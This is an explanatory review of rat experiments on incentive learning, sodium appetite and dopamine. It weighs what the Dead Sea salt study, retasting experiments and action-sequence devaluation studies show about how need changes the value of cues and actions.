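The ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. They send dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain that helps turn motivation into action. The accumbens connects to the ventral pallidum. The infralimbic cortex is part of the prefrontal cortex. An increase in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, over 333% in the group that saw the lever, was not statistically reliable. The increases in the ventral pallidum and infralimbic cortex of the rats that tasted salt were also not reliable. All these percentages are rough because each group had only about five rats.

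Rats that saw the lever had more Fos in several of these regions than rats that tasted salt. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the tasting group received a 3% solution instead of the 9% solution used in training.

Robinson and Berridge attribute the high activity to a synergy between the lever and the need, meaning that the two together did more than the sum of their separate effects. To show this, they would have needed a fifth group that saw the lever in its normal condition. The calculation is:

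synergy = (lever and need − need alone) − (lever alone − neither)

The experiment supplies every term except "lever alone", which could be large because a cue for something disgusting may also activate these regions. In *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how bodily needs affect dopamine, Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018) describe groups of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area that are excited by unpleasant events. The rats that saw the lever might therefore have shown some of the Fos even if they had still been avoiding it.

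There is better evidence that the need alone did not cause the midbrain activity. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared ten sodium-depleted rats with eleven normal ones and found no difference in Fos in the ventral tegmental area. This matches the result from Robinson and Berridge's second group and suggests that the lever contributed, alone or together with the need.

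Fos also cannot show that the active regions caused the attraction. It builds up over many minutes, so it cannot distinguish activity when the rats first saw the lever from activity during the nibbling that followed, and the measurements came from different rats from those in the behavioural test. Experiments that altered brain activity directly have had mixed results. Verharen and colleagues silenced the nucleus accumbens and found that rats started drinking salt solution less often, although they drank about as much each time. Blocking dopamine receptors in the same region did not affect their salt appetite. *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption* reports that sodium-depleted mice ate less of the saltiest jelly when researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons. These experiments measured eating and drinking, which may depend on different processes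 from approaching a cue, but they make it risky to infer from Fos that dopamine made the lever attractive.

### Does a salt cue release dopamine on the first test?

A more direct test is to record dopamine as a cue appears. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) did this in the nucleus accumbens with fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, which uses an electrode to detect changes lasting less than a second. Hsu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the study, describe its design.

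The experiment first tested the taste alone, by putting strong salt solution directly into the mouths of rats that had never encountered it. The solution triggered a burst of dopamine in sodium-deficient rats, but not in normal rats or in rats that had recovered from a deficiency. The dopamine response depended on the rats' need for sodium from their first encounter with the taste, as their facial reactions do.

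Later recordings support this. Verharen and colleagues measured the activity of dopamine neurons in six rats and found that salt pushed it below its resting level when the rats had normal sodium levels. When the same rats were short of sodium, salt raised it more than sugar did. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch* (2026), Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues followed sodium-depleted rats as repeated squirts of salt solution restored their sodium. Among the rats that became satiated, dopamine release dropped abruptly just before they lost interest in the salt, and only after they had received enough sodium to replace what depletion typically removes.

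Cone and colleagues got a different result with a cue. They trained rats, either in their normal condition or while short of sodium, to associate it with strong salt solution, and then recorded the response to it.

| Condition in training | Condition in test | Dopamine released at the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Short of sodium | No |
| Short of sodium | Short of sodium | Yes |
| Short of sodium | Normal | No |

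The rats in the top row were in nearly the same position as Robinson and Berridge's. They had learned about the cue when salt was unpleasant and met it again when they needed salt, but the cue triggered no burst of dopamine. Cone and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons begin to respond to a cue only after extensive experience of the outcome as something good. After that experience, the response depended on the rats' current need, as the bottom row shows, so a change of need could switch off a learned response even though it could not create one.

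This seems to conflict with the attraction that Robinson and Berridge saw, but there are at least two ways to reconcile the results. First, the rats in the top row may not have found their cue attractive. Hsu and colleagues do not mention whether the rats approached it. If the rats did not, the Dead Sea result may depend on details of the procedure, such as the use of a lever or the strength of the salt.

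Alternatively, a cue may become attractive without a burst of dopamine. The Fos results are compatible with this, because neurons in the accumbens receive signals from many other regions and can be active without extra dopamine. Dopamine might also rise more slowly. Robinson and Berridge cite evidence that sodium deficiency reduces the transporters that clear dopamine away, which could raise its general level, and a method designed to detect brief bursts could miss such a rise. In their account, the current state of these circuits rescales the cue's learned value, so a general rise might be enough to make the cue attractive. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to record dopamine and approach in the same rats when the cue first appears.

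The later recordings cannot settle this. Verharen and colleagues played the same tone before both sugar and salt, and sugar followed it three times out of four. Their rats licked slightly more during the tone when short of sodium, but they could not have known which solution was coming. Bazzino and colleagues studied the response to the taste itself.

The missing burst also counts somewhat against the idea that rats learn from everyday meals to value salt when they need it. A burst of dopamine at a cue usually indicates that an animal has learned to expect something good. If ordinary feeding had taught rats that saltiness is good during a shortage, the cue in the top row should have produced at least a small burst. But these were different rats in a different procedure, and weak learning from mild shortages might not have produced a burst large enough to detect.

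## Rats that must taste an outcome in a new need before working for it

The rats in the Dead Sea experiment received salt whatever they did. When rats have to work for an outcome and their need changes, they often keep working as before until they have consumed the outcome in the new need. The standard example is Dickinson and Dawson's studies of 1988 and 1989, in which hungry rats became thirsty.

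### Sugar water and pellets

The rats learned, while hungry, to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for dry food pellets. Dickinson and Dawson then deprived the rats of water instead of food and counted presses and pulls in an extinction test. According to Lopez and colleagues, the two researchers expected the rats to favour the sugar-water action if they knew which action produced which outcome and if thirst set the value of each outcome, because only the sugar water relieves thirst.

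The rats did not favour it. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes another group of rats that had extra sessions before training, in which pellets and sugar water arrived from time to time with no lever or chain in the box. Some rats had these sessions while hungry and others while thirsty. In the final test, when all of them were thirsty, only the rats that had been thirsty in the early sessions worked more for sugar water. The rats that had been hungry in those sessions were also familiar with both outcomes, so familiarity alone does not explain the difference.

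The rats consumed both outcomes in the thirsty sessions, so it is unclear whether they learned mainly that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty or that dry pellets are especially unappealing then.

Dickinson and Dawson gave incentive learning its name, but the psychologist Edward Tolman had already put forward the idea in 1949.

### Hungry rats that are no longer hungry

In experiments published in 1992, Bernard Balleine changed how hungry rats were, rather than replacing hunger with thirst. Half the rats first ate food pellets while they were not hungry. All the rats then learned, while hungry, to press a lever for such pellets. After this training, Balleine let some rats from each half eat freely and kept the others hungry.

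In the extinction test, full rats that had eaten the pellets only while hungry pressed as much as rats that were still hungry. Full rats that had previously eaten the pellets while full pressed less than every other group. Balleine found the same pattern with a solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate made from starch.

*Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) summarises a matching result for the opposite change. Rats that had learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while full did not press faster when Balleine made them hungry, unless they had also eaten that food while hungry. These results apply only to lever pressing, because hunger immediately affected how often the rats opened the flap in front of the food.

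All these rats had presumably felt full many times and had eaten ordinary chow while full. They did not learn from this how much they would want the pellets when full, so what they learned about one food seems not to have transferred readily to another.

In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues repeated the result with rats that went from hungry to full, and also trained some rats for much longer. Niv and colleagues report that these heavily trained rats pressed somewhat less when full, whether or not they had eaten the pellets while full before. The need for retasting therefore applies to actions that rats have practised only moderately. After long practice, pressing becomes a habit, and learning the outcome's new worth has little effect on it.

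### Thirsty rats that are given water

Lopez and colleagues tested whether thirst works the same way. They ran their experiment twice, with 16 rats each time. One run used a lemon-flavoured maltodextrin drink, and the other used sugar water made slightly bitter with quinine. The two runs gave similar results, so the researchers combined them, which gave eight rats in each of four groups.

Half the rats first drank the flavoured solution only while thirsty, after 22.5 hours without water, and half only while sated, with free access to water. Each rat had three half-hour sessions with the solution in a cage with no lever.

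All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the same solution. They first had two sessions in which the solution arrived without any pressing, then four half-hour sessions with the lever. The average wait before a press could earn another drink rose from 2 seconds to 30.

After the last session, half the rats in each set had free access to water again, and the others stayed on the 22.5-hour water deprivation schedule. The next day, every rat spent 30 minutes with the lever but received no solution. In a final session, pressing produced the solution again.

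The table gives the number of presses as a percentage of the number in the last training session.

| Drank the solution before training while | Condition in the tests | Presses without the solution | Presses once the solution returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% | 77% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

The most informative comparison is between the two sated groups, which had the same lever training, the same need in the test and the same number of earlier sessions with the solution. Rats that had drunk the solution while sated cut their pressing by more than half, but those that had drunk it only when thirsty kept pressing as if they were still thirsty.

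The difference between 40% and 107% probably exaggerates the effect. The sated rats in the second row pressed more than rats that were still thirsty, although free water should not make a rat work harder for a drink. This difference was not statistically reliable and may be due to chance, since the sated group had only eight rats. But Lopez and colleagues compared the 40% group with the other three groups combined, so the unexpectedly high 107% strengthened their main result. The 40% group differed from the two thirsty groups by only 13 and 26 percentage points.

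The final session supports the researchers' interpretation. Pressing now earned the solution again, after a test in which it had earned nothing, and three of the groups pressed more, as one would expect. In sated rats that had never drunk the solution while sated, pressing fell from 107% to 77%, presumably because drinking the solution showed them how little they now wanted it. Lopez and colleagues did not test this drop separately, but it is hard to explain if the rats had already known what the solution was worth to them.

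The rats' learning also seems to have applied only to the condition in which it took place. Rats that had drunk the solution while sated still worked for it when thirsty, at 66% of their training level against 53% for the other thirsty group. If the early sessions had made them value the solution less in every condition, they should have pressed less. Revusky had found in 1968 that rats drank relatively more of a flavour they had previously drunk when very thirsty, whatever their thirst at the time of the test. A lasting, general preference of that kind cannot explain how Lopez and colleagues' rats pressed.

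### One action changes more than another

With a single lever, the box itself could have caused the difference. The box signalled the solution, and tasting the solution earlier while sated could have made the box less exciting to the rats.

Lopez and colleagues therefore trained 36 more rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. Twelve never learned to pull the chain, which left 24. Before training, each rat had drunk one of the two solutions only while thirsty and the other only while sated. During training all the rats were thirsty, and each session gave them 15 drinks of each solution, so the box signalled both equally. By the end, they performed the two actions at almost the same rate, 6.0 and 6.2 times a minute.

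The researchers then gave the rats free access to water and tested them with neither solution available. Throughout the half-hour test, the rats were slower to perform the action that had produced the solution they had tasted while sated.

In the earlier sum b + c + p, b and c are the same for the lever and the chain, so the difference must come from p, the effect of knowing what each action produces. To show this effect, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that an action produces a particular solution, and that this solution is not worth much when the rat is not thirsty.

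Dickinson and Nicholas had found almost no sign that knowing what an action produces affected rats that worked for salt. Those rats had never tasted sodium while they were short of it, so they lacked the experience that the thirsty rats turned out to need. In both cases, this knowledge may affect behavior only after the rats have tasted the outcome in the new need.

In the lever-and-chain experiment, Lopez and colleagues tested every rat in a sated state, so the result shows a difference between the two actions but not how much the change in thirst reduced either one.

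### Rats that become thirstier

A rat might need experience to learn that a drink has lost value but not that it has gained value. Lopez and Paredes-Olay tested this by training rats with free access to water and then making some of them thirsty. They used similar solutions and again ran the experiment twice. Four of the 32 rats did not learn to press, which left seven in each group.

Thirst reliably increased pressing only in rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty before. Thirsty rats without that experience pressed about as much as rats that were not thirsty. Once pressing produced the solution again, both thirsty groups worked hard for it, with no reliable difference between them. The solution was therefore a good reward for the rats without that experience too, but they did not press more for it until they had drunk it while thirsty.

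The researchers gave the rats their extra experience both before training and just before the test, so the experiment cannot show whether the earlier sessions alone would have been enough. In the 1992 experiments, sessions before training were enough for the opposite change.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay also trained rats to press two levers, each for a different solution. Only ten rats completed this experiment. When they became thirsty, they pressed slightly more on the lever for the solution they had previously drunk while thirsty. An existing preference for that lever does not explain the result, because at the end of training they had pressed it less than the other lever, about 36 times compared with 42.

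Niv and colleagues observe that neither general drive nor generalisation decrement has a visible effect in moderately trained rats that have not consumed the outcome in the new need state. Each of these experiments is small, and failing to find a change is never conclusive. But the same result has recurred with increases and decreases in both hunger and thirst, and with several foods and drinks.

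### From thirst to hunger

The clearest exception comes from experiments that reversed Dickinson and Dawson's order of hunger and thirst. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either sugar water or salt water. When they were later hungry, the sugar-water rats pressed more than the salt-water rats, even though they had not yet drunk sugar water while hungry. The difference disappeared if the hungry rats also had a salt appetite.

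The box could have caused this difference, and a follow-up experiment showed that cues can have such an effect. Thirsty rats learned that one signal came before sugar water and another before salt water, regardless of what the rats did. The sugar-water signal later made them press a lever more than the salt-water signal did when they were hungry, but not when they were thirsty.

But cues were only part of the explanation. Other thirsty rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for salt water, so the box's influence was the same for both actions. The rats favoured the action that had produced sugar water when they were hungry, but not when they were thirsty. The change from thirst to hunger had apparently acted through their knowledge of what each action produced, whereas the change from hunger to thirst in the other rats had not.

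The experimenters attributed the contrast to an asymmetry between hunger and thirst. Niv and colleagues describe one such asymmetry: rats without water eat less of their dry chow, so after some days of thirst they are also short of food, while hungry rats with free access to water need not become thirsty. The rats that trained while thirsty may therefore have been partly hungry when they drank the sugar water, and could have learned its value in hunger before the test.

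This would make the exception another case of incentive learning. But if thirsty rats are also hungry, they should have favoured sugar water in the thirsty test too. Perhaps they did not because both solutions contained water and thirst was the stronger need. Experimenters could test the explanation by making rats thirsty for only a day at a time during training and letting them eat and drink freely in between. If the original rats learned what sugar water was worth because they were partly hungry, the immediate preference should then disappear.

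The same overlap complicates the experiments on thirst. Lopez and Paredes-Olay acknowledge that their thirsty rats may have learned how nourishing the solutions were rather than how well they relieved thirst. They reply that the rats worked harder for the solutions when thirsty than when sated. This does not fully rule out hunger, because thirsty rats that had eaten less would also want the sugar more. The rats still had to drink the solution in that state before its new value affected how hard they worked for it, but the need involved may have been a mixture of thirst and hunger.

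### Sugar water that may taste like water

Shipley and Colwill (1996) challenged Dickinson and Dawson's result more directly. Lopez and Paredes-Olay report that Shipley and Colwill trained hungry rats to perform one action for pellets and another for an 8% sugar solution. When the rats became thirsty, they favoured the sugar-water action at once, though they had shown no such preference when hungry. In another experiment, letting rats drink the solution while thirsty beforehand did not strengthen the preference, as it clearly should have if incentive learning were necessary.

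Dickinson and Balleine replied that the rats already knew from drinking plain water what such a dilute sugar solution was worth when they were thirsty. The two researchers also tested dilute sugar water themselves and, according to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, found the same immediate change as Shipley and Colwill.

This repetition makes it unlikely that Shipley and Colwill's result was a fluke and suggests that the strength of the solution matters. Lopez and colleagues used solutions of 20% sugar or maltodextrin, with an added flavour that made them even less like water. According to Dickinson and Balleine's account, the more a drink differs from water, the less a rat can rely on its experience of water.

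The account is plausible, but if an immediate change always counts as evidence of some earlier, similar experience, no result could count against incentive learning. Rats also may not confuse an 8% solution with water, since it is only a little less sweet than an ordinary soft drink. The claim needs an independent measure of similarity. For example, researchers could teach rats to avoid a sugar solution by pairing it with illness, then measure how much less plain water they drink. If incentive learning explains the results, the solutions whose aversion carries over most strongly to water should also be the ones whose value changes immediately.

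A more direct test would give rats only water with a strong, distinctive flavour to drink from an early age. These rats should need to taste dilute sugar water while thirsty before they work more for it. If they adjusted at once, experience of plain water could not explain the adjustment.

### What tasting supplies

A short formula describes how the rats in Lopez and colleagues' experiments appear to have judged an action:

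value of an action in a need state = probability that the action produces the outcome × learned worth of the outcome in that need state

Suppose a rat has learned that a drink is worth 10 when it is thirsty and 4 when it is sated (the numbers are invented). If half its presses produce the drink, a press is worth 5 when the rat is thirsty and 2 when it is sated. A rat that has had the drink only while thirsty has not learned what it is worth when sated. If it falls back on the value it learned during training, it values a press at 5 and keeps working after its thirst has gone. The formula, which multiplies the drink's value by the chance that a press produces it, leaves out the influence of the box but reproduces the main pattern of the results.

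In the 1992 experiments, the rats drank the solution in a different cage while sated, several days before they first pressed a lever for it, so drinking it could not have taught them what pressing would produce. They learned that during training, which was the same for all four groups. The rats that failed to adjust therefore had the same chance as the others to learn what the lever produced. The missing part of the formula was the solution's current value, which these rats did not use.

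A cached value for the lever cannot easily explain the behavior of the rats that did adjust. They had never pressed the lever while sated, so they could not have stored a value for pressing it in that state. They had to work out that value from what they had learned about the solution. Incentive learning therefore does extend value to an untried situation, but within a limit. A rat can evaluate an action it has never performed in its current need state, provided it has consumed the outcome in that state.

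Lopez and colleagues consider a theory of why a rat must first consume the outcome, even though its body can evaluate the outcome as soon as it arrives. The theory is based on the physiologist Michel Cabanac's proposal that need changes how pleasant a taste is. A rat might learn an outcome's value from its own reaction to the taste, so it would have to taste the outcome in a new need to learn its new value. Hunger strengthens rats' "liking" reactions to nourishing solutions, and lack of sodium does the same for salt. But Lopez and colleagues knew of no direct evidence that thirst has a similar effect, so applying the theory to their own experiments was an extrapolation.

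Need affects some learned behaviour even without this step. Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe experiments by Perks and Clifton (1996) on rats that had found food in one place and fluid in another. When hungry, the rats preferred the place where they had found food, and when thirsty, the place where they had found fluid. They did so whether or not they had previously consumed the food while hungry or the fluid while thirsty. Like Stouffer and White's rats, they could respond to a place that signalled the outcome without having learned that a particular action produced it. Dickinson and Balleine hold that needs act immediately on such Pavlovian associations but affect the value of an instrumental action only after incentive learning.

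Their theory does not explain one of the 1992 results. The box had become a signal for the solution, so giving the rats free access to water should have immediately weakened the box's effect on pressing, and the rats should have pressed somewhat less even without retasting the solution. Instead they pressed at 107% of their training level. Either the box had little influence in that experiment, or chance variation among the eight rats hid its effect.

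The size of the change in value does not explain why the Dead Sea rats adjusted immediately and these rats did not. Lopez and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which Hendersen and Graham trained rats in a hot room to avoid the heat from a lamp. In a cold room, the heat should have gone from bad to good, as salt did for the Dead Sea rats. But the rats kept avoiding it as much as before unless they had already felt the lamp's heat in the cold.

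## Why actions close to the outcome change first

Balleine's 1992 experiments with food pellets produced a second result by accident. To eat, each rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap in front of the food. Rats that had trained while hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Rats that had trained while full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

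The full rats kept working for food that they then did not collect. Both actions led to the same pellet, so the result is hard to explain just by whether a rat knows what the pellet is worth.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* points out that the flap may have smelled of food, and a smell could put off a full rat without any learning. In 1995 Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson therefore tested whether an action's position in the sequence explained the result.

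### Two actions in a row

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises experiments in which researchers took the flap away and taught rats to perform two actions in order for each pellet, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. When the rats were full of ordinary chow, they performed the second action less but not the first. If they had also eaten some pellets while full, they performed the first action less too, but this experience had no further effect on the second. The researchers used the lever and the chain in both orders, so the smell of food near one of them is an unlikely explanation.

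The 1995 study also found that removing the flap made ordinary lever pressing respond immediately to a change in hunger. Without the flap, the lever was the last thing a rat had to operate before it could eat. Retasting therefore seems to be necessary when the rat has to do something else between pressing and eating, but it is not necessary for lever pressing in general.

### Sugar water followed by illness

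An experimenter can also lower an outcome's value by pairing it with illness. Adams and Dickinson introduced this method for lever pressing in 1981. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then let them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. After several such pairings, the rats pressed less in an extinction test than rats that had eaten the pellets and been ill at separate times. Because the method leaves hunger and thirst unchanged, general drive cannot explain the difference.

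The pellets may have become a signal for illness, so that a rat expecting pellets also expected to be ill. Or the illness may have created an aversion that the rat discovered only when it next ate a pellet and found it disgusting. An experiment with several pairings cannot distinguish these two explanations, because the rat tastes the pellets again in each pairing after the first.

Balleine and Dickinson therefore used a single pairing in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in one session and received the injection right after it. In the extinction test, only the rats that had drunk the sugar water again after the injection pressed less, which supports the second explanation.

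Robert Rescorla challenged this conclusion in 1992 and 1994. He trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar solution, and then paired one outcome with illness a single time. The rats then less often performed the action that had earned that outcome, although they had not tasted it since the illness.

Balleine and colleagues reply that Rescorla's rats did not have to open a flap to reach the food. In their earlier experiments, rats opened the flap less after a single illness, whether or not they had tasted the sugar water again. Pressing the lever or pulling the chain in Rescorla's experiments may have changed in the same way, because it was the last step before the food.

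Besides lacking the flap, Rescorla's experiment used hungry rats instead of thirsty ones. It also compared two actions in the same rat, which can reveal a smaller change than comparing rates on one lever between rats. The reply was plausible because removing the flap had already had an effect when hunger changed, but it still needed to be tested with illness.

### The first action and the second after an illness

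In 2005 Balleine and colleagues used two actions in sequence and fixed the flap open. They trained 16 thirsty rats for 15 sessions to press a lever and pull a chain for water, half in each order. The rats then had one half-hour session in which the same sequence earned 20% sugar water. Eight received lithium chloride immediately afterwards and the other eight six hours later, a delay that had prevented any loss of value in the earlier experiments.

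In the sugar-water session, both groups performed 5.5 to 5.8 first actions and 6.5 to 6.9 second actions a minute. The next day, the rats had half an hour with the lever and chain but nothing to drink. The groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats that had become ill straight after the sugar water performed the second action less often. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about four times in a thousand.

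In a later session, the sequence earned sugar water again. The rats with the aversion soon reduced both actions, so the first action could still become sensitive to the drink's value.

In a second experiment, all 16 rats received lithium chloride straight after the sugar-water session. The next day, the researchers put them back in the box without the lever or chain. Half received 30 small drinks of sugar water and half received 30 of plain water. The table shows how the groups in both experiments compared in the extinction tests.

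| Comparison | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Illness immediately after sugar water, compared with illness six hours later | no reliable difference | lower |
| Sugar water again after illness, compared with plain water after illness | lower | no reliable difference |

The rats could not have learned anything new about the actions while the lever and chain were missing. They learned that the sugar water now tasted bad, and they applied this to the first action without further training. Both groups gave up working for sugar water at a similar rate when it returned, so the second tasting did not just strengthen a weak aversion.

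The experiments support the reply to Rescorla, because the last action before the drink changed without retasting in Balleine and colleagues' own apparatus. But each group had only eight rats, and the lack of further change in the second action is weak evidence because the illness had already reduced that action, so it had less room to fall.

### Dickinson and the watermelon

Dickinson had an experience like that of the rats. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Dickinson and Balleine wrote in 1993 that Dickinson had not eaten watermelon since.

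*Preference vs Aversion*, a set of philosophy course notes, presents the story as a puzzle. It is unclear why Dickinson set out if he already had the aversion when he woke up, or how a bite of harmless watermelon could have given him one if he didn't. The notes suggest that a person's preferences can differ from more basic states such as thirst and disgust. On this view, the illness had already made watermelon disgusting to Dickinson, but his plan to fetch some still relied on how refreshing it had been the day before.

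Walking to the stall corresponds to the rats' first action, which did not change until they had tasted the sugar water again. Seeing the fruit corresponds less closely to the second action, because it is a cue rather than something Dickinson did. The story is also one person's recollection, and that person helped develop the theory it illustrates, so it is useful as an example but not as evidence.

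In a correction added in January 2026, Byrnes notes that after the bite, even the distant idea of eating watermelon would probably have made Dickinson's stomach churn. At least in people, a bodily reaction can apparently spread to distant plans once they have tasted the food again.

### Why the first action lags behind

The rats must have connected the first action with sugar water in some way, because they performed it less after tasting the sugar water again. This rules out the simplest explanation, which is that rats do not connect the first action with the outcome and perform it only because it leads to the second. Something similar to that explanation does happen in Pavlovian learning. If a light signals a tone and the tone signals food, an animal may keep responding to the light after the food has lost its value.

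The first action may bring to mind only a vague idea of the outcome, which becomes more precise as the rat gets closer to the outcome. That would explain why illness affected the second action first. But as Balleine and colleagues point out, it does not explain why drinking sugar water with the lever and chain absent should make the rat's idea of the outcome less vague when it performs the first action.

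Balleine suggested a more complicated version in 2001. The second action is closer to the drink, so it may become linked to the drink's most noticeable features, such as sweetness, and the first action to less noticeable ones. Illness mainly spoils the noticeable features. When the rat drinks the sugar water again, it experiences the other features alongside the now unpleasant sweetness, and they become unpleasant too. This accounts for both experiments, but it assumes differences in the rats' expectations that nobody measured.

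The other possibility is that two processes are involved. The lever or chain that a rat uses just before drinking becomes a Pavlovian cue for the drink, and seeing it encourages the rat to act. Illness removes this encouragement immediately. The object used for the first action is a weaker cue, because the second object predicts the drink better. The first action therefore depends mainly on what the rat has learned about the drink's value by consuming it.

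Separate evidence supports this explanation. Corbit and Balleine found in 2003 that a separately trained signal for reward increased the second action in a sequence but not the first. Incentive learning affected only the first. Balleine's proposal about noticeable features does not by itself predict that such a signal would affect only one action.

*Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (2019) also provides evidence that the two influences can be separated. Rats pressed less on a lever whose reward had lost value, and suppressing dopamine neurons did not reliably change this. But cues that encouraged the rats to seek a reward did so through dopamine pathways. The study does not show that the same division explains the chain experiments, but it makes the two-process explanation more plausible.

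### Long practice

After extensive training, a rat can also keep pressing a lever out of habit when the food it produces has lost its value, as Adams showed in 1982. The usual explanation is that value passes from the food to the pressing itself over many repetitions, as in temporal-difference learning, so the rat presses without considering what the lever produces. Byrnes compares this to walking over to a shelf of sweets without noticing why.

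A rat without incentive learning knows what the lever produces but has not learned what that outcome is now worth, so consuming the outcome should teach it the new value. A rat that presses out of habit, by contrast, may have already learned the new value but does not use it when deciding whether to press.

In Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues' 1995 study, eating pellets while full did not make heavily trained rats press less, so they seemed to have formed a habit. But two further experiments in the study make that interpretation less certain. Extended training gives a rat more practice at pressing, but the rat also eats more pellets while hungry. When the researchers separated these two effects, they found that the extra pellets caused the insensitivity, not the extra practice. In the last experiment, they let heavily trained rats eat more pellets while full, and these rats did press less.

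The rats in that last experiment evidently still connected pressing with food. Eating pellets while hungry for so long may have made them slower to learn that the pellets were worth less when the rats were full. So an action that does not change after a little retasting may not be a habit, because more retasting might change it.

This also helps explain the two-action experiments. In the second one, the rats trained for 12 sessions before they first worked for sugar water. Retasting still reduced the first action, perhaps because the rats had worked for sugar water in only one session and had little experience of it as something good.

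More recent work suggests insensitivity can occur early in training as well as late. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained separate groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days to press a lever. Before an extinction test, the rats had an hour to eat either the reward they had worked for or ordinary chow. Eating the reward reduced pressing only in the rats trained for 8 days. Neither long practice nor a lack of retasting explains why the rats trained for 2 days kept pressing, since they had practised only briefly and had just eaten the reward, presumably until they were tired of it.

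### How far distance reconciles salt and thirst

In the Dead Sea experiment, the salt went straight into the rat's mouth as the lever withdrew. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* notes that in the thirst experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. The two results no longer conflict if behaviour close to an outcome responds to a new need immediately and more distant behaviour does not.

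| Behaviour | What the rat still had to do to get the outcome | Change before retasting |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the salt lever | nothing | yes |
| Opening the flap | eat or drink | yes |
| Second action in a sequence, no flap | go to the food or drink | yes |
| First action in a sequence, no flap | perform the second action, then go to the food or drink | no |
| Pressing a lever, with a flap | go to the flap and open it | usually no |

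Distance from the outcome cannot be measured by time alone. In the sugar-water session of the 2005 experiments, the rats were most likely to perform the second action within about two seconds of the first. Opening a flap probably takes less than two seconds. The salt lever appeared eight seconds before the squirt, and the rats were nibbling it within a few seconds. An eight-second wait therefore did not prevent an immediate change, but a delay of perhaps a few seconds that included another action did.

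What comes between the behaviour and the outcome may matter more than the length of the delay. The salt lever stayed in view until the salt arrived, so nothing interrupted the rat's expectation. A gap of a few seconds between the end of a signal and its outcome makes Pavlovian learning much weaker, even with no other action in between. Byrnes proposes that bodily predictions, such as the expected taste of salt, fade quickly when something intervenes. If so, both an empty gap and an extra action could weaken learning.

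The two experiments also used different outcomes and needs, and rats may have a stronger innate response to salt when they lack sodium than to sugar water when they are thirsty. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Dickinson and Nicholas's rats worked for sodium and then became short of it, and knowing that pressing produced sodium had almost no effect on how much they pressed. A need for salt does not seem to automatically change the value of an action further from the outcome.

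Distance cannot explain every result, either. Newly thirsty rats adjusted immediately only when the sugar solution was dilute, even though its strength does not affect how many steps a rat must take to reach it. Distance also does not explain why rats that went from thirst to hunger adjusted without retasting.

A fairer comparison would test thirst with the Dead Sea procedure. Hungry rats could learn that one lever signals a squirt of strong sugar water into the mouth and another signals a squirt of liquid food. If distance from the outcome explains the difference, making the rats thirsty should immediately make the sugar-water lever more attractive to them relative to the other. If it did not, something about salt or sodium deficiency would be a better explanation.

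Some later experiments do not fit a simple rule about distance. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, describes a study in which Ostlund and colleagues recorded whether rats went to the food opening after each press. When a reward lost its value, the rats pressed less for it but went straight to the food opening after a larger share of their presses. Balleine's full rats had instead pressed without collecting the food. Ostlund and colleagues' rats may have learned to press and approach as a single unit, in which case the two movements were no longer separate steps at different distances from the food.

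Even the response to a food cue may not change immediately. In a 2020 study, *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, researchers gave rats extended training with a lever that signalled food, then paired the food with illness. Sign-trackers approached as much as before, while the other rats, which included goal-trackers, approached less. In the Dead Sea experiment, both sign-trackers and goal-trackers had changed. The 2020 study used illness instead of a new need, and the food went from good to bad, whereas the salt in the Dead Sea experiment went from bad to good. Either difference could matter. The direction of the change could matter because habit may keep a rat approaching a lever it has long enjoyed approaching, but cannot make it approach one it has always avoided.

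## Whether an animal can want what it has never liked

In 2012 the addiction researcher Roy Wise wrote that yesterday's rewarding effects of a food or drug establish today's craving for it. Robinson and Berridge disputed this view with the Dead Sea result. Their rats went to the salt lever although strong salt had only ever disgusted them, so past pleasure cannot be the only source of "wanting".

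That leaves open what attracted the rats to the lever. The new need might have made the lever attractive directly, whatever they expected of the salt. Or they might have approached it because they expected to enjoy the salt this time. Distinguishing these explanations requires separate measures of "wanting" and "liking", and ways of changing one without the other.

### Measuring the pull of a cue and the pleasure of a taste

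Experimenters measure "wanting" by the effort a cue provokes, as well as by approach and nibbling. A rat learns that a sound comes before sugar and, in separate sessions without the sound, learns to press a lever. The experimenter then plays the sound while the lever is available and withholds all rewards. The rat presses more during the sound, an effect psychologists call Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. The rat has never earned anything by pressing during the sound, so the sound itself must be adding motivation.

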